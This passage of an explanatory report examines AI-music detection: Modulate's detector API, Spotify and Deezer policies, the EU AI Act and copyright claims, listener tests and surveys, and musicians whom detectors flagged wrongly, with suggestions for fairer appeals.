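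Spotify's procedure is still a useful model for handling uncertain findings. Its review team starts with artists above a certain audience size and notifies those it identifies as AI personas, who can then disclose or appeal. Listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify determined it. If Spotify determined it, the badge is worded more cautiously, as "Likely AI Persona", according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September*.

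Audio detection has a smaller role at Spotify. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes an October statement in which the company said it identifies spam by combining listener behaviour, upload patterns, metadata and results from several outside AI detectors, which it didn't name. It added that detection "has limitations, and it will only get harder as generative AI evolves". Spotify is at least the right kind of customer for Modulate, though it doesn't plan to rely on any single detector.

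With the statement, Spotify reported removing more than 75 million "spammy" tracks from the service and taking more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations. Holt (2026) pointed out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that the company hasn't necessarily deleted the second group. Neither figure is a count of AI-generated music, because Spotify's idea of spam includes duplicates and artificially short tracks that people may have made themselves. The 75 million figure may not be new, since Spotify gave the same number in September 2025 for the preceding 12 months.

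Modulate claims on its product page that Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and most other major services "require AI disclosure or restrict AI monetization". This is roughly right for Apple. Spotify's credits are optional, and its badge affects recommendations, not payment. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that YouTube Music has recently introduced AI labels, but labeling a track doesn't in itself restrict its monetization.

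### Where the API would fit at a distributor

Modulate suggests its API to distributors such as DistroKid, TuneCore and CD Baby as a check on uploads before they reach the streaming services. A distributor already has the audio file and can ask for a declaration at the same time, so it can compare the two:

| | Detector finds generated music | Detector finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader declared AI use | Pass the declaration on | Pass the declaration on, since the AI may have written the lyrics or melody |
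| Uploader declared nothing | Hold the track and ask | Deliver, and watch for suspicious streams |

Only the tracks in the lower-left cell need more work. As an invented example, suppose a distributor receives 10,000 tracks a day, of which 4,400 are generated, and uploaders declare half of those. If its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it flags 1,980 of the 2,200 undeclared generated tracks and 56 of the 5,600 human-made ones. Reviewing all 2,036 at two minutes each would take about 68 hours a day. Fewer than 3% of the flags would be mistakes, so a tired reviewer could approve every one and nearly always be right.

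It would be better to write to the uploader first. If four-fifths of the uploaders of generated tracks then declare or withdraw them, and every wrongly flagged musician objects, 452 tracks remain for review, of which 56, about one in eight, are human-made. The reviewer then has fewer tracks to check and more reason to take each objection seriously.

People are poor at recognising generated music by ear, so reviewers need evidence of how the artist made the track, such as session files, separate stems or earlier versions. The window scores can show where to look. If the API flags only a chorus, the distributor can ask for the vocal recordings of that chorus. The distributor should also save the full reply and the date, because Modulate updates its models and the reply contains no version number. Otherwise, a musician who appeals three months later could get a different score for the same file,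 and nobody would know why. A different reviewer should handle the appeal and be able to release the track even if the score is high.

Fraudsters will adapt to any such system, and Modulate's open sign-up makes that easier. Someone with 500 generated songs could run them through the API for about $2, alter the ones it flags, and upload only the versions that pass. A distributor could reduce the damage by keeping its thresholds secret and using a second detector that the public can't query. It could also limit how many tracks a new account can deliver, which works even on songs that fool every detector.

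### Modulate's rivals

More public information is available about Deezer than about any other competitor. Its commercial page, *Detect AI music*, is aimed at distributors, royalty societies and other streaming services, which are largely the customers Modulate wants.

| | Modulate | Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Verdict, separate vocal and instrumental scores, four-second windows | AI indicators, reports and audit trails; can name the generator |
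| Access | Open sign-up with a published price | By contacting the company |
| Published error figures | 95% precision | Misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones |
| Known use on music | No customer named | Deezer's own catalogue, Sacem, EJI and *Billboard* |

Sacem is the French royalty society. EJI, a Hungarian society for performers' rights, became a licensee of Deezer's detector in March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry, Deezer now*. *Billboard* uses the detector to find AI-generated songs in its charts.

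Deezer's error figures are self-reported, but they are much more useful than Modulate's because they include both recall and a false positive rate. A customer can calculate precision from them. In a catalogue where 1% of tracks are generated, they imply that about 99% of flags would be correct. Independent tests of detectors built on Deezer's published method found far more false positives, as earlier sections described. The commercial system may be better than those versions. Reuters reported that Deezer had trained it on 94 million songs, thousands of times as many as most researchers have.

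Modulate's best argument against Deezer is that separate vocal and instrumental scores are useful for hybrid tracks, which are only partly AI-generated. Deezer's figures and policies concern fully generated music, for which a single score is enough. Newer rules also cover hybrid tracks. Apple's applies to any "material portion" and Bandcamp's to any "substantial part", so a distributor that supplies them could use the separate scores. Modulate hasn't shown that its scores are accurate on such tracks.

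Pex, Vobile, Ircam Amplify and ACRCloud also sell AI music detectors. Vobile's changelog gives customers more information about updates than Modulate provides. MUSEBENCH independently tested Ircam Amplify's product itself, with mixed results. Neither Modulate's product nor Deezer's commercial system has had an independent test.

Some detectors are free. Quicksilver runs on the listener's own computer and looks mainly for traces of Suno and Udio. According to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI problem is so bad random people are stepping in*, SoullessMusic, a public database of suspected generated music on Spotify, uses a detector that its developer built from open models, including ones from the SONICS project. SoullessMusic and the site SlopTracker both classified an act called Qajar Jazz as generated. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence when the detectors were trained on the same public data,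 because they can make the same mistake, so a distributor that buys a second detector's verdict should ask what data each detector was trained on.

### Two legal claims on the product page

Modulate tells companies licensing music that, under US Copyright Office guidance, "purely AI-generated works without meaningful human authorship" can't be copyrighted. This matches the Office's position. Its January 2025 report on copyrightability concluded that writing prompts doesn't by itself give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Copyright can still protect what a person contributes, such as lyrics or a creative arrangement of generated material, and the Office decides case by case.

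Modulate's page says that the detector lets licensing companies "verify content before contracts are issued", but a verdict on the audio can't establish who owns the music. If a songwriter writes words and a melody and has Suno perform them, the detector should flag the recording, yet the songwriter may own the copyright in the song. The detector should pass a band's recording of a tune that a generator composed, although part of what the customer is paying for may have no owner. Stim, the Swedish royalty society, made a similar objection to Deezer's detector, telling Reuters that such technology can't resolve questions about the underlying composition and its ownership. A flag does give a licensing company good reason to ask who wrote the song.

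Second, Modulate says that the EU AI Act requires disclosure of generated content "in covered contexts", and that its detector helps platforms find undisclosed uploads before they create "compliance exposure". Article 50 of the Act does require disclosure, but mainly from companies other than these platforms. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. Companies that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently creative or satirical work. A deepfake in this sense resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic, so a cloned Taylor Swift vocal could qualify, but a song by an invented singer may well not.

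Neither duty requires a streaming service to search its uploads for generated music. A service that runs its own generator would have to mark the output, but it wouldn't need a detector to identify it. The page's phrase "covered contexts" is vague enough to be defensible, but a platform that bought the API because it thought Article 50 required a detector would have misunderstood the law.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market, such as Suno and Udio, another six months to comply with the marking rule. Once generators mark their files, reading the mark will cost a distributor much less than analysing the sound, and it will need a detector such as Modulate's mainly for unmarked tracks.

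## Listening tests, surveys and musicians wrongly flagged

In most tests so far, people trying to tell generated music from human-made music by ear have done little or no better than guessing. That is a good reason to want a detector, but it also makes a wrong flag hard to dispute, because a musician can't rely on a reviewer to hear that the music is human-made. The best-known test may, however, underestimate listeners' ability.

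### What counted as failing

Deezer paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Ipsos ran the survey online from 6 to 10 October 2025, with quotas to keep the samples nationally proportional. Participants heard three tracks and judged which, if any, were entirely AI-generated. Two were, and one was real. In Deezer's press release, Wendel reported that 97% of participants failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

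A participant who got even one of the three tracks wrong failed, as O'Brien pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of guessers would fail, compared with 97% of the participants.

They may simply have assumed that people made most of the music. Suppose that listeners can't hear any difference and call each track AI-generated 20% of the time. To pass, they have to say "AI" twice and "human" once, in the right places:

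0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

That is almost exactly the result. But listeners with some ability to tell the tracks apart could produce it too. If they said "AI" for 18% of generated tracks and only 5% of real ones, 3.1% would pass. Results for each track would distinguish between these explanations, but Deezer's release doesn't include them. The survey also tested its 9,000 participants on only three songs, which is a very small sample of music.

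Pappas quoted the 97% in his launch essay without explaining what counted as failing.

### Pairs of songs, and professional ears

A fairer test gives listeners two songs and asks them which one is generated, so they can't call everything human, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) used this design, with human-made songs by independent artists on Jamendo. The listeners were paid crowd-workers and volunteers, whom the researchers first recruited from the computer science and music departments of a Brazilian university. When the researchers paired songs at random, the listeners did no better than guessing. Scientific American, apparently describing the same study, reported that listeners were right 53% of the time and that the generated songs came from a Reddit board for Suno users.

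Listeners did better when the two songs were similar in style, presumably because fewer other differences distracted them. A reviewer at a distributor usually hears one song with nothing to compare it to, which is harder. Comparing the song with the artist's earlier recordings might help a little.

Professional musicians apparently do only slightly better than chance. The University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?* reports this result from the university's SAND Lab but gives no percentage and no number of musicians or songs, so "slightly better" could mean 52% or 60%. The lab's main paper on the subject, *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), lists tests of four automated detectors among its key findings but no listening test.

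An informal quiz had a similar result. James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review generated a song in each of 12 genres, found similar human-made ones and asked his newsroom to tell them apart. Longreads (2025) quotes him as reporting an average score of 46%, with worse results for some instrumental genres.

People also make false accusations without using detection software. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years' experience, remade a song he had first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for their opinions. About 10% of them brought up AI, according to 凤凰网, and some doubted that he had written the song. According to the same article, people online accused the Chinese producer Le Xiaojun of using AI for an arrangement, then apologised after he posted a 24-minute video of project files.

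### What people want on the label

In the Ipsos survey, 80% agreed that services should clearly label music that is 100% AI-generated. Among the 6,791 participants who used streaming services, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending such music, 45% wanted to filter it out and 40% said they would skip it. Still, 66% said they would listen to it at least once.

Deezer, which paid for the survey, labels generated music and sells a detector. Ipsos ran the listening test before asking the survey questions, and 71% of participants said the results surprised them. People who have just learned that they failed may be keener on labels than people who haven't thought about generated music. Still, 80% is a big majority, and the order of the questions probably doesn't account for all of it.

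An AI label may also change how much people like the music. In ProMarket (2026), researchers summed up their studies by saying that consumers prefer AI music until they learn that it's AI. If the label itself puts people off, a human musician wrongly labeled as AI would presumably lose listeners too.

In the LANDR survey, 87% of artists used AI somewhere in their work. This doesn't contradict the demand for labels, because Ipsos asked the general public about music made entirely by AI, while LANDR asked artists about any use at all, which could include cleaning up a noisy recording or getting help with a lyric. LANDR sells music software, including automated mastering, and Pappas doesn't mention how many artists it asked or how it found them. If it surveyed its own customers, the figure is probably too high for musicians in general.

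A yes-or-no label would still cause problems if the figure were much lower. In September 2026, a Chinese music platform automatically marked a new song by the singer Huang Tingting as "AI-assisted". Her studio replied that people had written and sung it and that AI had only processed some audio late in the arrangement. If so, the label was accurate, yet listeners began to doubt her. They wanted to know whether the singer and songwriter were real, which they couldn't tell from the label.

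Li Xiaoying, a professor at the Communication University of China, has proposed a standard with three categories: partly generated, fully generated and undetermined. It would also record AI use separately for jobs such as lyrics, singing and mastering. The "undetermined" category is sensible because it gives platforms an accurate label to publish when a detector's score is middling.

### Twenty-three covers and seven old songs

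The most detailed complaint about detectors comes from Coloured Tears, a project by André Grafert, a musician from the Hamburg area. In June 2026 he released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man. He says he made them with ordinary music software and no generative AI. International Artist Marketing, a music publicity agency, ran them through the detector at SubmitHub, a service for musicians and playlist curators. The detector flagged all 23 as probably AI-generated or AI-assisted. Spot checks with Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud gave similar results.

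The agency then tested Twice a Man's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven when the agency submitted YouTube links, but classified all seven as human-made when the agency used audio from Spotify. SubmitHub replied that poor-quality YouTube files can cause errors, and that its percentages don't measure how much of a song AI made.

The seven old songs are better evidence than the 23 new ones. Nobody could have generated them with AI in the 1980s, so every flag was certainly wrong, whereas we have only Grafert's word that the covers are human-made. Only the files of the old songs have changed, so compression is the most likely cause. MUSEBENCH didn't test whether compression makes detectors flag human-made music, but judging by these seven songs, it probably can. An artist whose song is wrongly flagged after compression should ask for a new check using the original studio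 file.

A detector that gets one of an artist's songs wrong will often get the others wrong too, so the 23 flags shouldn't count as 23 separate mistakes.

This case may also have shaped the wider news coverage. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, summarised a Digital Music News report of 4 November on wrong flags from the same four tools. Boisvert wrote that electronic music is wrongly flagged most often, including songs from the 1980s, and named darkwave, post-punk and electro as affected genres. That description closely matches Coloured Tears and Twice a Man. Release Magazine's *Twice a Man praise cover albums by Coloured Tears* credits the covers with a "contemporary darkwave vibe". The list of risky genres may therefore come largely from one musician's albums and the band he covered, rather than from a survey of many genres.

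Four days later, in the same publication, King (2026) warned in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat a detector's estimates as verdicts, and gave the example of a "93% human" score. If such scores are well calibrated, 93 of every 100 tracks with this score are human-made. A platform that held all 100 because they scored below 100% would inconvenience 93 musicians to catch seven generated tracks.

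### Musicians stopped by their distributor

Two cases at the distributor TuneCore had more serious consequences. In April 2026, TuneCore's parent company, Believe, tightened its policy to block music made with unlicensed AI generators, even if AI made only part of a track. The same month, TuneCore flagged Zao, an American metalcore band that had been a customer for more than ten years, as the band prepared to release the EP *Pillars*.

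Zao published a video of its recording session. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) describes drifting timing, breath noises, separately recorded drums and cymbals, and the lack of a click track (the metronome musicians usually hear while recording). "If we were using AI," the band wrote, "it did its job poorly." At first, Zao couldn't reach anyone who could explain the decision, and it considered releasing the music only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the problem after the band's complaint attracted attention.

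TuneCore held up *So Many Roads*, an album by the veteran Jamaican dancehall singer Papa Michigan, because it found signs of generative AI in one song, "Who Can Be Against Me". Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that he posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. He also appealed and asked for a human review, but eventually removed the song so that the album could come out on 14 August.

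In September, a Chinese producer who goes by Hai Xian Mian complained that QQ Music had labelled several songs as AI music, including one from 2016, before Suno existed. The producer sent separate stems for some of them, but the platform still asked for more proof. The songs used VOCALOID, software whose synthetic voice sings the notes and words a producer programs. A detector that checks for artificial voices, as Modulate's does, could easily mistake such a song for AI music.

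Other reports are harder to assess. Wieduwilt quotes an artist whose distributor rejected several appeals. Prompted by a friend's video, Gouveia (2026) wrote in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that a crackdown at DistroKid was deleting real artists' music. Universal Music Group had sued DistroKid in September, alleging that it distributed infringing recordings and low-quality AI-generated content, which DistroKid denies. The lawsuit gave DistroKid a reason to remove too much rather than too little, but doesn't prove that it did so.

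None of these reports names Modulate. The four detectors in the November coverage belong to other companies, and TuneCore flagged Zao two months before Modulate launched its product. The cases show what can happen to musicians when a detector is wrong, and Modulate's customers could treat people the same way, but the cases provide no evidence about how often Modulate's detector errs.

### Why electronic music is at risk

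There are good technical reasons to expect detectors to wrongly flag electronic music, even if the list of genres comes from few cases. A synthesizer can hold a note far more steadily than a violinist. A drum machine may play the same snare recording on every beat, and a sequencer puts each note exactly on time. Pitch correction removes much of the natural drift in a voice. If a detector has learned that small irregularities indicate a human performance, it is more likely to flag music without them as AI-generated.

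iMusician, another distributor, makes the same point on its blog, where it lists repetitive structures, perfectly quantized rhythms (notes moved exactly onto the beat), heavily processed vocals and polished electronic production. None of these is unique to generated music. A detector that searches for decoder peaks could also mistake steady synthesizer tones for them. Modulate admits to trouble with heavily processed tracks, so it may share some of these weaknesses.

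Zao plays metal without a click track and Papa Michigan recorded with a live band, so irregular human playing clearly doesn't guarantee that a track won't be wrongly flagged. The loose timing that Zao offered as proof would persuade most people who watched the video, but it may not have affected the detector's result, which could have depended on the sound of the final mix.

### How often it happens

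Case reports can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many musicians the same detectors handled correctly. At the scale of a large streaming service, even an excellent detector would make many mistakes in a year, and a terrible one might still attract only a few articles. The reported cases also favour people who can get attention. Zao had fans and a trade press to complain to, while an unknown musician with 30 listeners might give up, or never find out why a song had disappeared from recommendations. Some reported cases may also not be mistakes, since some musicians who deny using AI are lying.

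A controlled test in *The AI Music Arms Race* is more informative. Ircam Amplify's detector wrongly flagged seven of 150 human-made tracks (4.7%), according to 凤凰网. With so few tracks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. (The 4.7% in the earlier illustration of Modulate's precision is a coincidence.) MUSEBENCH later measured a rate of 9.0% for the same company's detector on a larger sample.

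### What happens without detection

Musicians can also be harmed when detectors miss AI-generated tracks. Time (2026) reported that the musician Ormella found an AI song on her own artist page. It got a thousand plays on its first day, which would earn the fraudster only a few dollars, but the same song appeared under other titles on another singer-songwriter's pages. A scammer who does this to hundreds of artists could make a lot of money. In March 2026 Spotify introduced an optional feature that lets artists review releases before they appear on their profiles. This stops the fraud more directly than a detector would, but only for artists who turn it on.

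Distributors currently catch little AI-generated music. Wu and colleagues submitted tracks they had generated with AI to 11 distributors, five of which say they won't distribute such music. Nearly all failed to identify the tracks as AI-generated, and two rejected them for reasons unrelated to AI. With a Suno or Udio subscription, a song costs less than two cents to generate, so uploaders can afford to have most of their songs fail. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of AI music on Spotify gets few or no plays.

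The SAND Lab's estimate of AI-generated releases probably comes from Wu and colleagues' data, in which they labelled Spotify tracks by looking up the same recordings on Deezer. If so, the estimate depends on Deezer's detector and can't independently confirm Deezer's own figure.

Asking uploaders to be honest has limits too. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that SubmitHub analysed a million tracks and found AI in 38% of them, yet 31% of creators denied it. Calling this a disclosure gap assumes that the detector is right whenever it disagrees with a musician. Suppose that the 31% refers to flagged tracks, that the detector misses nothing and that it wrongly flags 5% of human-made tracks. About 33,000 of the roughly 118,000 denials, more than a quarter, would then be true, though most would still be false.

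The two kinds of harm also fall on people differently. The rough estimate from Deezer's figures puts bot streams of generated tracks at 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams. If Deezer paid royalties on those streams, a musician who should earn $1,000 a year would lose between $9 and $26. A wrongly flagged musician can lose a whole release. The small losses may well be larger when added up over every artist, which justifies screening but not making a few musicians bear all the harm from its mistakes.

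### Appeals that work

Cyanite, a music-AI company, says the main risk of detection is wrongly flagging human-made music, and argues that detectors should support human decisions instead of making them. Whether human review protects musicians depends on how quickly it happens and what evidence the reviewer accepts.

Papa Michigan could appeal, but that helped him little while his whole album was held back. TuneCore could have released the other songs and held back only the disputed one. That would have done him much less harm if the flag was wrong, while still keeping a correctly flagged song off streaming services. A deadline for the distributor to answer appeals would also help, because artists plan publicity around a release date.

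Telling musicians that a song has been flagged matters just as much. They know there is something to appeal when a distributor rejects a song, but if a streaming service quietly drops it from recommendations, they may see only a fall in plays, with no way to connect it to a detector.

Evidence that a person made a song is harder to provide. Session files helped Zao, but someone who recorded to tape in 1984 has none, and a person who records a song in one take at home may keep only the final file. Separate stems are weaker proof than they used to be because some generators can export them. That may be why QQ Music wanted more. A reviewer could also accept dated demos, a video of the recording or an earlier release of the same song. For the 2016 song, a reliable release date should have been enough.
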